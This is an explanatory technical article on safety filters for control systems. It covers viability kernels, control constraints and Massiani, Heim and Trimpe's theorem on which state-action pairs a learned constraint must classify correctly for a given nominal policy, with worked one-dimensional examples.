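# Safety constraints defined relative to a nominal control policy, and how accurately they must be learned

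## Failure, viable states and safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks every action the controller proposes and changes those that would lead to failure, such as a car leaving the road or a walking robot falling over. Engineers often want to use a controller whose safety they cannot prove, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, and a filter lets them deal with safety separately from the task. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) brought the many versions of this idea into one framework in *The Safety Filter*.

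A filter works from a constraint, which is a set of permitted pairs of situation and action. For most machines nobody can write down the exact constraint, so researchers approximate it or learn it from data, and the result contains mistakes. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) proved in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a filter can still choose exactly the right actions when its constraint is wrong about many pairs. Which pairs must be classified correctly depends on the controller.

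### States, actions and failure

The state s of a system is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. For a car on a track, it might consist of position, heading, speed and turn rate. The action a is what the controller can set, which for the car is acceleration and steering. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state, a = π(s), and the nominal policy is the one whose actions the filter checks. Time runs in steps, and the dynamics T give the next state, s' = T(s, a). The failure set contains the states the system must never enter. Massiani and colleagues assume that a system that enters this set stays there and can take no further action.

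A system with a single number as its state is small enough to solve by hand:

s' = 2s + a, with a between −0.5 and 0.5, and failure when |s| exceeds 1.

The state s is like the lean of a stick balanced on a fingertip. Without any action, the lean doubles at every step. The action can push against the lean, but only with limited force.

Forbidding every action whose next state is a failure, which here means permitting only actions with |2s + a| ≤ 1, is not enough to keep the system safe. Suppose s = 0.4 and the nominal policy proposes a = 0. The next state is 0.8, which is not a failure, so the rule permits the action. At 0.8, even the strongest corrective push, a = −0.5, leads to 1.1, so no action can prevent the failure that the previous action made unavoidable. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint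 now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) has probably the smallest illustration in the literature. A toy spaceship hovers above the ground in one of a few discrete states and can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. State 5 is a crash. In state 4 the spaceship has not yet crashed but will, because gravity near the ground is too strong for its thrusters.

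Looking further ahead helps, but no fixed number of steps is enough. The one-dimensional system can survive n more steps only from states with |s| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ. The limit is 0.75 for one step and 0.625 for two, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it. From s = 0.5001, the system can survive twelve steps but not thirteen. Model-predictive control, which plans a new trajectory at every step, addresses this by constraining where the planned trajectory ends. It also needs an accurate model and a computer fast enough to plan while the machine is moving. The alternative is to work out in advance which states make failure unavoidable.

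### The viability kernel and the viable set

The viability kernel, S_V, is the set of all states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. Equivalently, S_V is the largest set of non-failure states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The name comes from viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how systems can evolve under constraints they must always satisfy.

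For s' = 2s + a, the kernel is |s| ≤ 0.5. If |s| ≤ 0.5, the action a = −s is available and gives s' = 2s − s = s, so the state can be held in place indefinitely. If |s| > 0.5, the state exceeds the bound by e = |s| − 0.5. The strongest push towards zero gives |s'| = 2|s| − 0.5, so the new excess is 2e. Since even the best action doubles the excess, |s| eventually passes 1.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the corresponding set for a simulated car on a race track and found the same pattern. The set shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed rises, because a fast car close to the edge is still on the track but doesn't have enough room to turn or brake before leaving it.

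A filter chooses actions, so it needs the same information about pairs of state and action. The viable set, Q_V, contains every pair (s, a) whose next state lies in the viability kernel, and all other pairs are unviable. In the example the viable set is |2s + a| ≤ 0.5, with a inside its limits. The further the state is from zero, the fewer viable actions remain:

| State s | Viable actions | Share of all actions |
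|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 to 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 only | a single point |
| 0.6 | none | none |

Negative states mirror these. On a plot of a against s, the kernel and the action limits form a square with sides of length 1, and the viable set is a slanted parallelogram inside it. For s between 0 and 0.5, the viable actions span a length of 1 − 2s, which gives an area of 0.25. The negative side adds another 0.25, so viable pairs cover an area of 0.5. The unviable pairs fill the other 0.5, as two triangles in opposite corners of the square. Outside the kernel every pair is unviable, so a filter can do nothing useful there.

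The viability kernel S_V is the projection of the viable set Q_V onto states, meaning the set of states that appear in at least one state-action pair in Q_V. This holds because every state in the kernel has a viable action and no state outside it does.

All of this assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state. If an unknown disturbance of size up to 0.1 is added to s' at each step, the example's kernel shrinks to |s| ≤ 0.4, because part of the action's range must be reserved to counteract the disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general versions, which require safety under every disturbance within a bound, or with a stated probability.

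### Control constraints

Sets other than Q_V can also keep a system safe. Massiani and colleagues define a control constraint as a set of state-action pairs in which every pair leads to a state with at least one action in the set. From any state in the set's projection onto the state space, a policy that always picks from the set never runs out of actions and never fails. Checking each pair once is enough to verify this, without predicting trajectories.

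A control constraint can have zero area. The line a = −s, for |s| ≤ 0.5, is an example, because each pair on it returns the system to the state it started in, where the same action is available again. The line's projection onto the state space is still the whole kernel. The single pair (0, 0) is also a control constraint, but it protects only one state.

The viable set Q_V is the largest control constraint. If a pair (s, a) is in a control constraint, its next state has an action in that constraint, the state after that has one as well, and so on forever. The next state therefore belongs to the viability kernel, and the pair belongs to Q_V, so every control constraint is a subset of Q_V. Q_V is itself a control constraint because each of its pairs leads into the kernel and every state in the kernel has a viable action.

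The converse is false, since a subset of Q_V need not be a control constraint. One example is the set of viable pairs with |s| ≤ 0.25. It includes the pair (0.25, 0), which leads to s = 0.5, where the set contains no actions. A policy confined to this set can therefore get stuck, even though every pair in it is viable. Restricting the next state as well, to |2s + a| ≤ 0.25, repairs the set. The repaired set keeps the state within 0.25 of zero forever, but it also forbids many harmless actions.

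According to Massiani and colleagues, removing pairs from a control constraint preserves safety as long as every state keeps at least one action. The union of two control constraints is also a control constraint, so a designer has a range of constraints to choose from. A filter is more permissive the fewer viable actions it forbids, and the filter built on Q_V is the most permissive one that is still safe for every policy.

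### The filter

The most common kind of safety filter chooses the permitted action nearest to the nominal one. If K is the set of permitted state-action pairs, the filter at state s returns the action a that minimises |a − π(s)|² subject to (s, a) being in K. If the nominal action π(s) is permitted, the filter returns it unchanged. Other objectives can replace distance. K should include its boundary, as Q_V does in the example, because otherwise there may be no nearest action.

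With K = Q_V, the filter for the one-dimensional system caps the action. For positive s, it returns the smaller of π(s) and 0.5 − 2s. Suppose the nominal policy always outputs a = 0 and the state starts at 0.1. The filter lets the state double to 0.2 and then to 0.4. From 0.4, the nominal action would lead to 0.8, so the filter returns −0.3, the nearest viable action, and the state moves to 0.5. The only viable action there is −0.5, so the filter returns it at every step from then on. The system is safe but stays on the edge of the kernel, as expected when a filter interferes as little as possible with a policy that keeps pushing the state outwards.

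Filters can also switch between the nominal policy and a fallback policy. Wang and colleagues describe a filter of this kind, in which a monitor checks each proposed action and the fallback policy takes over when the monitor rejects it. If the fallback policy in the example pushes towards zero as hard as it can, the state repeatedly cycles through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and back to 0.1, with two nominal actions followed by two full-strength corrections. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of jerky motion when the nominal policy repeatedly drives a system towards the boundary, and they say the nearest-action form makes smoother corrections.

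*Human-AI Safety* proposes applying safety filters to conversation. In its hypothetical example, an AI system is about to give advice that could lead someone to put the wrong bowl in a microwave, and a filter changes the wording to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

The viability kernel and the viable set depend on the dynamics and the failure set, not on the nominal policy π. A filter built on Q_V therefore works with any π, which is why Schoellig and colleagues can describe safety filters as independent of the control policy. The filter's output still depends on π, because the filter selects the permitted action nearest to π(s). For a given nominal policy, large parts of the constraint are unused in most states.

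### Terms from reinforcement learning

Many nominal policies, and many of the methods for learning constraints, come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the value function V_π(s) is the total discounted reward to expect when starting in s and following the policy π. The action-value function Q_π(s, a), or Q-function, is the total to expect after taking action a first and following π from then on. (Q_V, the viable set, is a set of pairs and not one of these functions.)

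The subscript π matters for safety because an action-value function for failure depends on the policy followed after the first action, whereas viability depends on whether any policy could avoid failure. Suppose the reward is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise. The pair (0.25, 0) leads to s = 0.5. If the policy from then on is a = −s, the state stays at 0.5 and the action-value is 0. If the policy is a = 0, the state goes to 1 and then to 2, which is a failure, and the action-value is negative. The pair is viable in both cases because the first policy avoids failure.

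Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, to find out what they do. In a simple scheme called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Data are on-policy when the policy being trained collected them, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older policy or a human demonstrator.

Another approach is to put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves under mild assumptions that, if the penalty is at or above some finite size, the best policy for the penalised reward avoids failure wherever it can and is also the best of the safe policies for the original task. However, the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and a very large one can impair learning. The guarantee also applies only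 to the optimal policy, which a program still in training does not have.

### Why the sets are hard to compute

The example can be solved by hand because its dynamics and limits are linear. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, describes the linear case as an exception and calls the general problem extremely challenging. The classical method divides the state space into a grid and starts with every cell that is not a failure. It then removes each cell from which no action leads to a remaining cell, and repeats until nothing changes. In one dimension, this gives the sequence above (1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on) and takes a computer almost no time.

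Grid methods become impractical as the state gains dimensions, because each one multiplies the number of cells. For their five-dimensional car, Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth dimension with fifty points would raise that to roughly eight billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions. A robot arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) reported that faster algorithms for special classes of system reach six to ten dimensions and approximate the true set from inside or outside. Control barrier functions, which describe a safe region by a formula, take less computation, but Schoellig and colleagues note that they generally cover only part of the kernel and are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

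Neural networks can represent safe sets in far more dimensions than a grid can. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained them on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. The resulting sets are approximate. *ConDR* (2026) points out that such methods recover the true answer only in the limit where the network's error vanishes over the whole domain, and no finite training run reaches that limit.

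Errors in a model also cause errors in the set computed from it. If the real stick falls a little faster than the equations predict, some of the states marked as viable are not. This is a reason to learn the constraint from the machine's own behaviour, without a model of the dynamics, as Heim and colleagues did. Their method aims to learn the entire viable set, and their proof that the estimate converges assumes unlimited random sampling of state-action pairs, including those that end in a crash. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe objected that learning the whole set takes far too many samples and is often unnecessary. A filter around one given policy has to classify correctly only the viable action it should end up choosing and a limited group of unviable actions, called the critical set, that it would otherwise choose instead.

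## The constraint that a given nominal policy needs

Massiani and colleagues write OPT(K) for the nearest-action filter built on a set K of permitted pairs:

OPT(K)(s) is the action a that minimizes J(s, a) = ||a − π(s)||² among those with (s, a) in K.

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, which for a single-number action is the absolute difference. If two actions tie for the least distance, OPT(K)(s) contains both. The objective is standard. Schoellig and colleagues give the same least-distance problem for filters built on control barrier functions, with a condition on the barrier function in place of K.

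The special case π(s) = 0, in which the filter selects the smallest action that keeps the system viable, goes back at least to Aubin (1984). *Slow and Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Problems* studied continuous-time systems that use the smallest viable control at every moment, and called their trajectories slow, or lazy. For a state that has to stay on the surface of a sphere, this control cancels only the part of the drift that would carry the state off the surface. Aubin's "heavy" trajectories change the control as slowly as possible, which amounts to using a filter with the previous action as its nominal action.

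When K = Q_V, the filter returns the viable action nearest to π(s). Call this the best viable action at s. Since Q_V is usually unknown, Massiani and colleagues look for all other sets K with OPT(K) = OPT(Q_V). Any such K can replace Q_V for this particular nominal policy, even if the two sets are very different.

The filter on Q_V, which is the standard that a learned K has to match, is "best" only in the sense that it minimises the cost of the present step. In the example s' = 2s + a, a filter around π(s) = 0 lets the state drift from 0.1 to the edge of the kernel and then holds it there. A single push of −0.2 at the start would have brought the state to zero, where the nominal action never needs correcting.

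### The critical set

For the filter to return the best viable action at s, K has to contain that action. No other viable action at s matters, since all the others cost more. K also has to leave out every unviable action that the filter might take instead, and these make up the critical set. A pair (s, a) is critical if it meets three conditions:

- the state s lies in the viability kernel S_V;
- the pair is unviable, so (s, a) is not in Q_V;
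- J(s, a) ≤ J(s, a*), where a* is a best viable action at s.

Imagining a ball centered on π(s) that grows until it first touches a viable action makes this easier to see. The ball is an interval if the action is a single number, and a disc if the action combines steering and acceleration. The points of contact are the best viable actions, and every other available action in the ball, including those on its surface, is critical. K must therefore contain the points of contact and no other action in the ball, but it can include or exclude any action outside it. If the nominal action is viable, the ball is a single point and no action at that state is critical.

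Take π(s) = 0 and s = 0.4. The viable actions run from −0.5 to −0.3, so the best one is −0.3, with a cost of 0.09. The critical actions run from just above −0.3 up to and including 0.3. Those above 0.2 push the state past 1 immediately, while the others, such as a = 0, lead to a state that has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. K has to forbid both kinds, because the filter would otherwise select one of them.

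The actions from 0.31 to 0.5 are more dangerous than most of the critical ones, because even the smallest leads to 1.11, a failure at the next step. K may still permit them. The action −0.3 is closer to zero than any of them, so the filter never picks them as long as K permits −0.3.

The action 0.3 shows why the third condition uses ≤ rather than <. Its objective value is 0.09, the same as that of −0.3. If K permitted both, the optimisation could return the one that leads to failure.

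The same calculation at other states gives this table for π(s) = 0:

| State s | Best viable action | Critical actions | Unviable actions that K may permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | there are none |
| 0.1 | 0 | none | above 0.3, up to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | none | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | above −0.1, up to 0.1 | above 0.1, up to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | above −0.3, up to 0.3 | above 0.3, up to 0.5 |
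| 0.5 | −0.5 | above −0.5, up to 0.5 | there are none |

Up to s = 0.25, the nominal action is viable and the filter does not change it, so K can be wrong about every unviable action there. As s increases past 0.25, the critical actions spread outwards from zero in both directions, until at s = 0.5 they include every action except −0.5.

In the square of states and actions inside the kernel, the critical set has an area of 0.25, half that of the unviable pairs. The best viable actions form a curve, which has no area. So for this nominal policy, a learned constraint has to be correct on a quarter of the square and along one curve, and its labels elsewhere don't affect the filter.

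The critical set also depends on the cost function. A designer might double deviations above the nominal action before squaring them. At s = 0.4, the cost function would then assign (2a)² to an action a above zero, and the critical actions would extend up to 0.15 instead of 0.3.

Later work uses "critical set" more broadly. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 paper for the critical set but defines it as all unviable actions at viable states, regardless of the nominal policy. In the example, this set has an area of 0.5, twice that of the narrower set. The broader definition suits the paper's subject, policies that give every action some probability, because such a policy may eventually propose any unviable action.

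### Theorem 6 and its proof

The main result of the 2021 paper is Theorem 6. Let K be a closed set (one that includes its boundary) that contains all the best viable actions. Then OPT(K)(s) = OPT(Q_V)(s) for every state s in the viability kernel if and only if K contains no critical pair. Massiani and colleagues call such a K an admissible constraint.

K must exclude the critical set and contain the best viable actions, though the paper's abstract mentions only the first requirement. Without the second, the empty set would qualify, because it excludes every critical pair, but a filter built on it would have no actions to choose from.

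The proof proceeds one state at a time. For a state s in the kernel, let K[s] be the set of actions that K permits at s, and let c* be the cost of a best viable action there.

Suppose first that the two filters agree, so that OPT(K)(s) = OPT(Q_V)(s). The least cost in K[s] is then c*. If K[s] contained a critical action a, then a would belong to OPT(K)(s), because J(s, a) ≤ c* by the definition of the critical set. But every action in OPT(Q_V)(s) is viable, and a is unviable, so K[s] cannot contain a.

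Conversely, suppose that K contains no critical pair, and let a be an action that the filter on K returns at s. K[s] also contains a best viable action, which has cost c*, so J(s, a) ≤ c*. If a were unviable, the pair (s, a) would meet all three conditions for being critical, and K would not contain it. So a is viable. Every viable action has cost at least c*, so J(s, a) = c* and a is a best viable action.

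We still need to show that the filter on K can return every best viable action. Each one is in K[s] by assumption and has cost c*, which the previous step showed is the lowest cost in K[s]. So OPT(K)(s) contains them all, and the two sets are equal.

Ties for the best viable action are rare in one dimension but arise naturally in higher dimensions. A car heading straight for an obstacle may be able to avoid it equally well by swerving left or right, in which case both manoeuvres are best viable actions. The theorem requires K to contain both, so a constraint that permits only the left swerve is not admissible, even though its filter is just as safe at that state and stays just as close to the nominal action.

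### What the theorem assumes

Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, but the proof does not use them. It compares K with a closed target set and would work for any such set, including a smaller one designed to withstand disturbances. With disturbances of up to 0.1 in the example, the target set becomes |2s + a| ≤ 0.3. For π(s) = 0 and s = 0.3, the best action is then −0.3, and the actions from just above −0.3 up to 0.3 are critical. The dynamics do matter for concluding that the filter is safe, because each action the filter returns must lead back into the kernel.

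The nominal policy is also deterministic, which Massiani and colleagues assume to simplify the exposition. It has to stay fixed because the critical set changes whenever the policy does.

Q_V has to be closed because otherwise there may be no best viable action to compare with. Suppose the actions in the example could come arbitrarily close to −0.5 and 0.5 without reaching them. The kernel would then lose its end points, and at s = 0.4 the viable actions would be those strictly between −0.5 and −0.3. For each of these, another viable action would be slightly nearer to zero, so the minimisation would have no solution. K has to be closed for the same reason, but the proof does not need this condition inside the kernel. There, if K contains a best viable action and no critical ones, that action is the minimum.

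The theorem covers only states inside the kernel. No pair outside it is critical, so K can permit everything or nothing there.

A further assumption is that the filter finds the true minimum over K, which can be harder with an admissible K than with Q_V. Schoellig and colleagues note that the one-step problem for a barrier-function filter is convex when the dynamics are linear and the barrier function is concave. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global minimum, so a solver that only moves to better nearby actions still finds the best one. At s = 0.4, the permitted actions might be −0.5 to −0.3 together with 0.31 to 0.5. Such a solver, starting at 0.5, would stop at 0.31, where every neighbouring permitted action is worse, and the system would fail at the next step. Permitting 0.31 is harmless only if the solver compares both intervals.

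### Admissible constraints and control constraints

An admissible constraint need not be a control constraint, so a state-action pair that it permits may lead to a state with no permitted action. To show this, we can enlarge Q_V from the example by adding all pairs with a ≥ 2s − 0.49 for s between 0 and 0.5, and their mirror images for negative states. At s = 0.4, the enlarged set permits the viable actions and all actions from 0.31 upwards.

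The enlarged set is closed, contains the best viable actions and avoids the critical set, so it is admissible for π(s) = 0. It covers nearly three quarters of the square, and about a third of the pairs it permits lead to failure. For example, the pair (0.4, 0.4) leads to the state 1.2, which is in the failure set, where there are no further actions. The enlarged set is therefore neither a control constraint nor a subset of Q_V.

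The filtered system is still safe from every state in the kernel, because the filter on the enlarged set returns the same viable actions as the filter on Q_V. This safety depends on both the constraint and the nominal policy, so the system could crash under a different nominal policy with the same set.

The line a = −s is a perfectly safe control constraint, but it is not admissible because it leaves out most of the best viable actions. At s = 0.1, for example, the nominal action 0 is viable and needs no correction, but the filter built on this line returns −0.1.

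Every control constraint lies inside Q_V and so contains no critical pairs. A closed control constraint is admissible exactly when it contains all the best viable actions. An admissible constraint that lies inside Q_V is a control constraint, because each of its pairs leads into the kernel and it contains a best viable action for every state in the kernel.

The smallest admissible constraint contains only the best viable actions. In the example, it has zero area and the enlarged set has an area of nearly 0.75, yet the filters built from them behave identically. A constraint's coverage of the viable set is therefore a poor guide to how well it works with a particular controller.

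### Why a constraint need not be conservative

Methods for learning safe sets usually aim for an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the true safe set, so that no unsafe state is labeled safe. *ConDR* trains a network so that its learned unsafe set contains the true one, and modifies the training objective to keep the network from labeling every state unsafe. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) applies a safety margin to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions. A factor β scales the region of dynamics that the method guards against. The safe set is certain to be an inner approximation when β is at least the largest ratio of prediction error to model uncertainty over all state-action pairs, including pairs that the filter would never choose. Raising β above that ratio only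 makes the set more conservative.

Massiani and colleagues call this practice very reasonable, because only a conservative approximation keeps its guarantee in general. A filter built on a control constraint protects the states it covers whatever the nominal policy does, which is useful to a designer who expects to change controllers. They argue that a filter around one fixed controller doesn't need protection that holds for every policy. For such a filter, many sets that are too large are also admissible.

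They also say that the admissible family includes most conservative approximations, which seems to be an overstatement. The slightly tighter constraint |2s + a| ≤ 0.49 is a control constraint and leaves out very little of Q_V, but at s = 0.4 it permits no action above −0.31 and so excludes the best viable action. Whenever the filter corrects a nominal action, the best viable action lies on the boundary of the viable set, which a safety margin removes. A uniform margin therefore makes a constraint inadmissible for any nominal policy that needs correcting, although a small margin changes the filter's output only a little.

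Barrier functions can have a larger effect of the same kind. The filter that Schoellig and colleagues describe uses a function b that is non-negative on the safe set, and it requires b(s') − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)), where α limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. In the example, b(s) = 0.5 − |s| has the entire kernel as its safe set. With α(r) = r, the condition becomes |2s + a| ≤ 0.5, which gives the same filter as Q_V. With α(r) = r/2, it becomes |2s + a| ≤ 0.25 + |s|/2, and the filter starts correcting the nominal action 0 once |s| exceeds 1/6 instead of 0.25. So even a filter whose safe set is exactly right can forbid actions that the nominal policy could take safely.

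The freedom that Theorem 6 describes also depends on learning a set of state-action pairs. *ConDR* and many other methods learn a set of states, and a filter can then permit an action whenever the next state is in the set. Marking a state as safe therefore permits every pair that leads to it. For example, marking 0.8 as safe would permit the pair (0.25, 0.3), which is harmless because the filter returns 0 at s = 0.25, but it would also permit (0.4, 0), which is critical. From s = 0.5, critical actions lead to every state from just above 0.5 up to 1.5, so the set can include none of these. It must also include every state in the kernel, because the best viable actions between s = −0.25 and s = 0.25 lead to all of them. For π(s) = 0, the kernel is the only set of states that gives the right filter, whereas a set of pairs can be wrong on three quarters of the square and still give it.

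The drawback of that freedom is that a set of state-action pairs lies in a higher-dimensional space than a set of states. For a robot arm with six joints and a motor at each, the state has twelve dimensions and the actions add six more.

The theorem also bears on how researchers score learned constraints. Wang and colleagues report how often each method marks unsafe states as safe and safe states as unsafe. They also report the car's safety rate and the number of gates it passes with the filter on. The misclassification rates include errors even if they never affect the car. The driving results reflect only errors that change what the car does, so they are closer to what admissibility requires, though they cover only the situations that came up in the test.

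Other researchers had already looked for ways to learn about safety only where a decision depends on it. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause objected that existing algorithms learn about the safety of all decisions. In their method, GoOSE, another algorithm suggests a decision. If GoOSE cannot yet classify the suggestion as safe, it tries decisions that it already considers safe and that are informative about the suggested one. GoOSE gathers evidence about one suggestion at a time and avoids unsafe trials. Theorem 6 identifies all the pairs that matter for a whole policy but gives no way to learn about them without causing failures.

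### Exactness at the edge

The theorem leaves most of the constraint free, but the constraint must be exact at the action the filter selects. Suppose the nominal action π(s) is unviable, and let a* be the viable action nearest to it. Suppose also that the machine can execute every action on the straight line from a* to π(s), as it can when each motor has a lower and an upper limit. Every action on this line other than a* is nearer to π(s) than a* is, so none of them is viable and all of them are critical. K must therefore contain a* and exclude actions arbitrarily close to it.

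At s = 0.4, K must permit −0.3 and forbid −0.2999. If K also forbids −0.3, the filter returns a stronger correction than necessary. If K permits −0.2999, the filter returns that action and the state moves to 0.5001, just outside the kernel, where failure is unavoidable.

This strictness applies only at states where the filter has to correct the nominal action. At s = 0.1, K must permit the action 0 but can treat all other actions in any way. At every state between 0.25 and 0.5, the permitted actions must end exactly at 0.5 − 2s, with critical actions immediately above. A constraint learned from a finite number of samples will almost never match that line exactly. Theorem 6 establishes when two filters behave identically, but it does not bound how far their behaviour can differ when K is slightly wrong.

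## How the choice of nominal policy changes the accuracy required

In the example s' = 2s + a, the critical set has an area of 0.25 when the nominal policy is π(s) = 0. Choosing another nominal policy does not change the kernel or the viable set, but it moves the point from which the filter measures distance, which changes the critical set. The areas and worked examples below are derived from the definition of the critical set and Theorem 6, and are not published results.

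### Three policies compared

By symmetry, we only need to consider positive states. At a state s between 0 and 0.5, actions up to u = 0.5 − 2s are viable, and those from there to the limit of 0.5 are unviable, a range of length 2s. Let p be the nominal action. If p is at most u, the filter does not change it and no action is critical. If p is above u, the best viable action is u, and the critical actions run from just above u to 2p − u, or to 0.5 if that is smaller. Their length is the smaller of 2(p − u) and 2s.

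The policy π(s) = −s keeps the state constant. Its action −s never exceeds 0.5 − 2s inside the kernel, so the critical set is empty.

The policy π(s) = 0 exceeds u once s passes 0.25. The length is then 2(2s − 0.5) = 4s − 1, and counting both signs of s the area is

2 ∫ (4s − 1) ds from 0.25 to 0.5 = 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

The policy π(s) = 0.5·sign(s) pushes outwards as hard as it can. Its action is unviable at every state except zero, and 2(p − u) = 4s is always more than 2s, so every unviable action is critical:

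2 ∫ 2s ds from 0 to 0.5 = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

| Nominal policy | Area of critical set | Share of unviable pairs | States where the filter on Q_V does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −s | 0 | none | the whole kernel |
| 0 | 0.25 | half | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 0.5·sign(s) | 0.5 | all | only 0 |

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls the states in the last column the filter-inactive set and uses this set to compare different filters around the same policy. For the filter on Q_V, these are also the states without critical actions. An unviable nominal action has a cost of zero, so it is always critical.

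All unviable actions at s become critical once the nominal action reaches 0.5 − s, the middle of the unviable range. The outward push therefore does not have to be extreme. At s = 0.4, a nominal action of 0.1 is enough.

### An admissible constraint does not transfer

At s = 0.4, the enlarged set K that was admissible for π(s) = 0 permits the actions from 0.31 to 0.5 as well as the viable ones. The outward policy's nominal action is 0.5, which K permits, so the filter passes it unchanged and the next state is 1.3, a failure.

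This K also permits a = 0.5 at every positive state up to 0.495. This outward action causes failure immediately from states above 0.25, and from lower states it moves the system out of the kernel, so failure follows a little later. The constraint that gave exactly the right filter for one controller therefore fails with another from almost every starting state.

The viable set does transfer to the outward policy. With that policy, the filter on Q_V returns −0.3 at s = 0.4, and the system moves to 0.5 and stays there. Hsu and colleagues state as a general proposition that a filter that overrides only actions that would leave the maximal safe set lets the designer ignore safety when choosing the task policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares the result to a bubble-wrapped environment.

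Switching in the other direction, from a bold policy to a mild one, keeps the system safe, but the filter may override nominal actions that were already safe. A constraint that is admissible for the outward policy contains no unviable pair in the kernel, so its filter cannot choose one under any nominal policy. But the constraint needs to contain only the outward policy's best viable actions, which for positive s are a = 0.5 − 2s. Suppose K contains only those best actions and is used to filter π(s) = −s. At s = 0.1, the nominal action would hold the state at 0.1, but the only permitted action is 0.3, which moves the state to 0.5, the edge of the kernel.

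As early as 2018, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* argued that most existing techniques tied safety to a specific policy, and possibly to a specific task, which limits how far their certificates generalise.

When a learned filter is imperfect, its effect can depend on the policy it is applied to. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports tests of the same filters on two policies for a simulated robot that has to pull the middle block out of a small tower. The first policy was trained by reinforcement learning and the second by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. A filter that had learned only from labelled failures reduced the first policy's failure rate from 41% to 30%, but the second policy's rate rose from 44% to 51%. A version that also treats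 unfamiliar situations as failures reduced the rates to 20% and 15%, though 28% of the second policy's runs then ended with the task unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter. The rise to 51% may be chance, and the filters had not been fitted to either policy, so this is not a strict test of transfer. Still, the results are what one would expect if the two policies run into different errors in the same constraint.

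### Policies that propose more than one action

A stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution, and the filter corrects each draw. To match the filter on Q_V on every draw, K must satisfy the conditions of Theorem 6 for every action the policy may propose. This means K must exclude the union of the critical sets and contain the best viable action for each draw.

Suppose the policy is zero plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The draw that pushes outwards hardest decides which actions are critical, and the area is

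2 [∫ (4s − 0.8) ds from 0.2 to 0.4 + ∫ 2s ds from 0.4 to 0.5] = 2 (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.34,

compared with 0.25 without noise. K must also contain every viable draw, and these fill a band with an area of 0.10, where the noiseless policy needed only a curve. The same noise gives the policy π(s) = −s a critical set too, with an area of 0.02.

Gaussian noise in the nominal policy gives every action some probability. Every unviable action is then critical, and every viable action is the best one for some draw, so K has to equal Q_V inside the kernel. The uniformly random policy in one of the experiments by Massiani and colleagues needs the whole viable set for the same reason.

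The theorem applies equally to an error that affects the filter's action constantly and one that affects it once in a thousand visits. Suppose K's only error at s = 0.4 is to permit the action 0.4. The filter chooses that action whenever the draw is above 0.05, which makes it nearer to 0.4 than to −0.3. This happens on 31% of visits if the noise around zero has a standard deviation of 0.1, and on 0.6% if the standard deviation is 0.02.

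A filter can also compare actions with the nominal policy's whole distribution instead of one sample from it. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) does this for policies that mix distinct strategies. Its filter plans the safe trajectory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the policy's distribution. If the filter's output is close to a single action, it is roughly the most likely permitted action, and the critical actions are the unviable ones at least as likely as the most likely viable action.

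This can make the critical set much smaller. For example, at s = 0.4, a policy might propose actions near 0.4 with probability 0.7 and near −0.4 with probability 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most likely viable action is then −0.4, and only actions within about 0.065 of 0.4 are critical. A nearest-action filter applied to actions drawn from this policy would need K to exclude every unviable action at that state.

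A third approach is to sample several actions and pick a safe one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this on vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter first simulates the movement the policy would carry out. If it predicts a violation, such as pushing an object that is not part of the task, it simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. With an exact simulator as the predictor, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two families of benchmarks.

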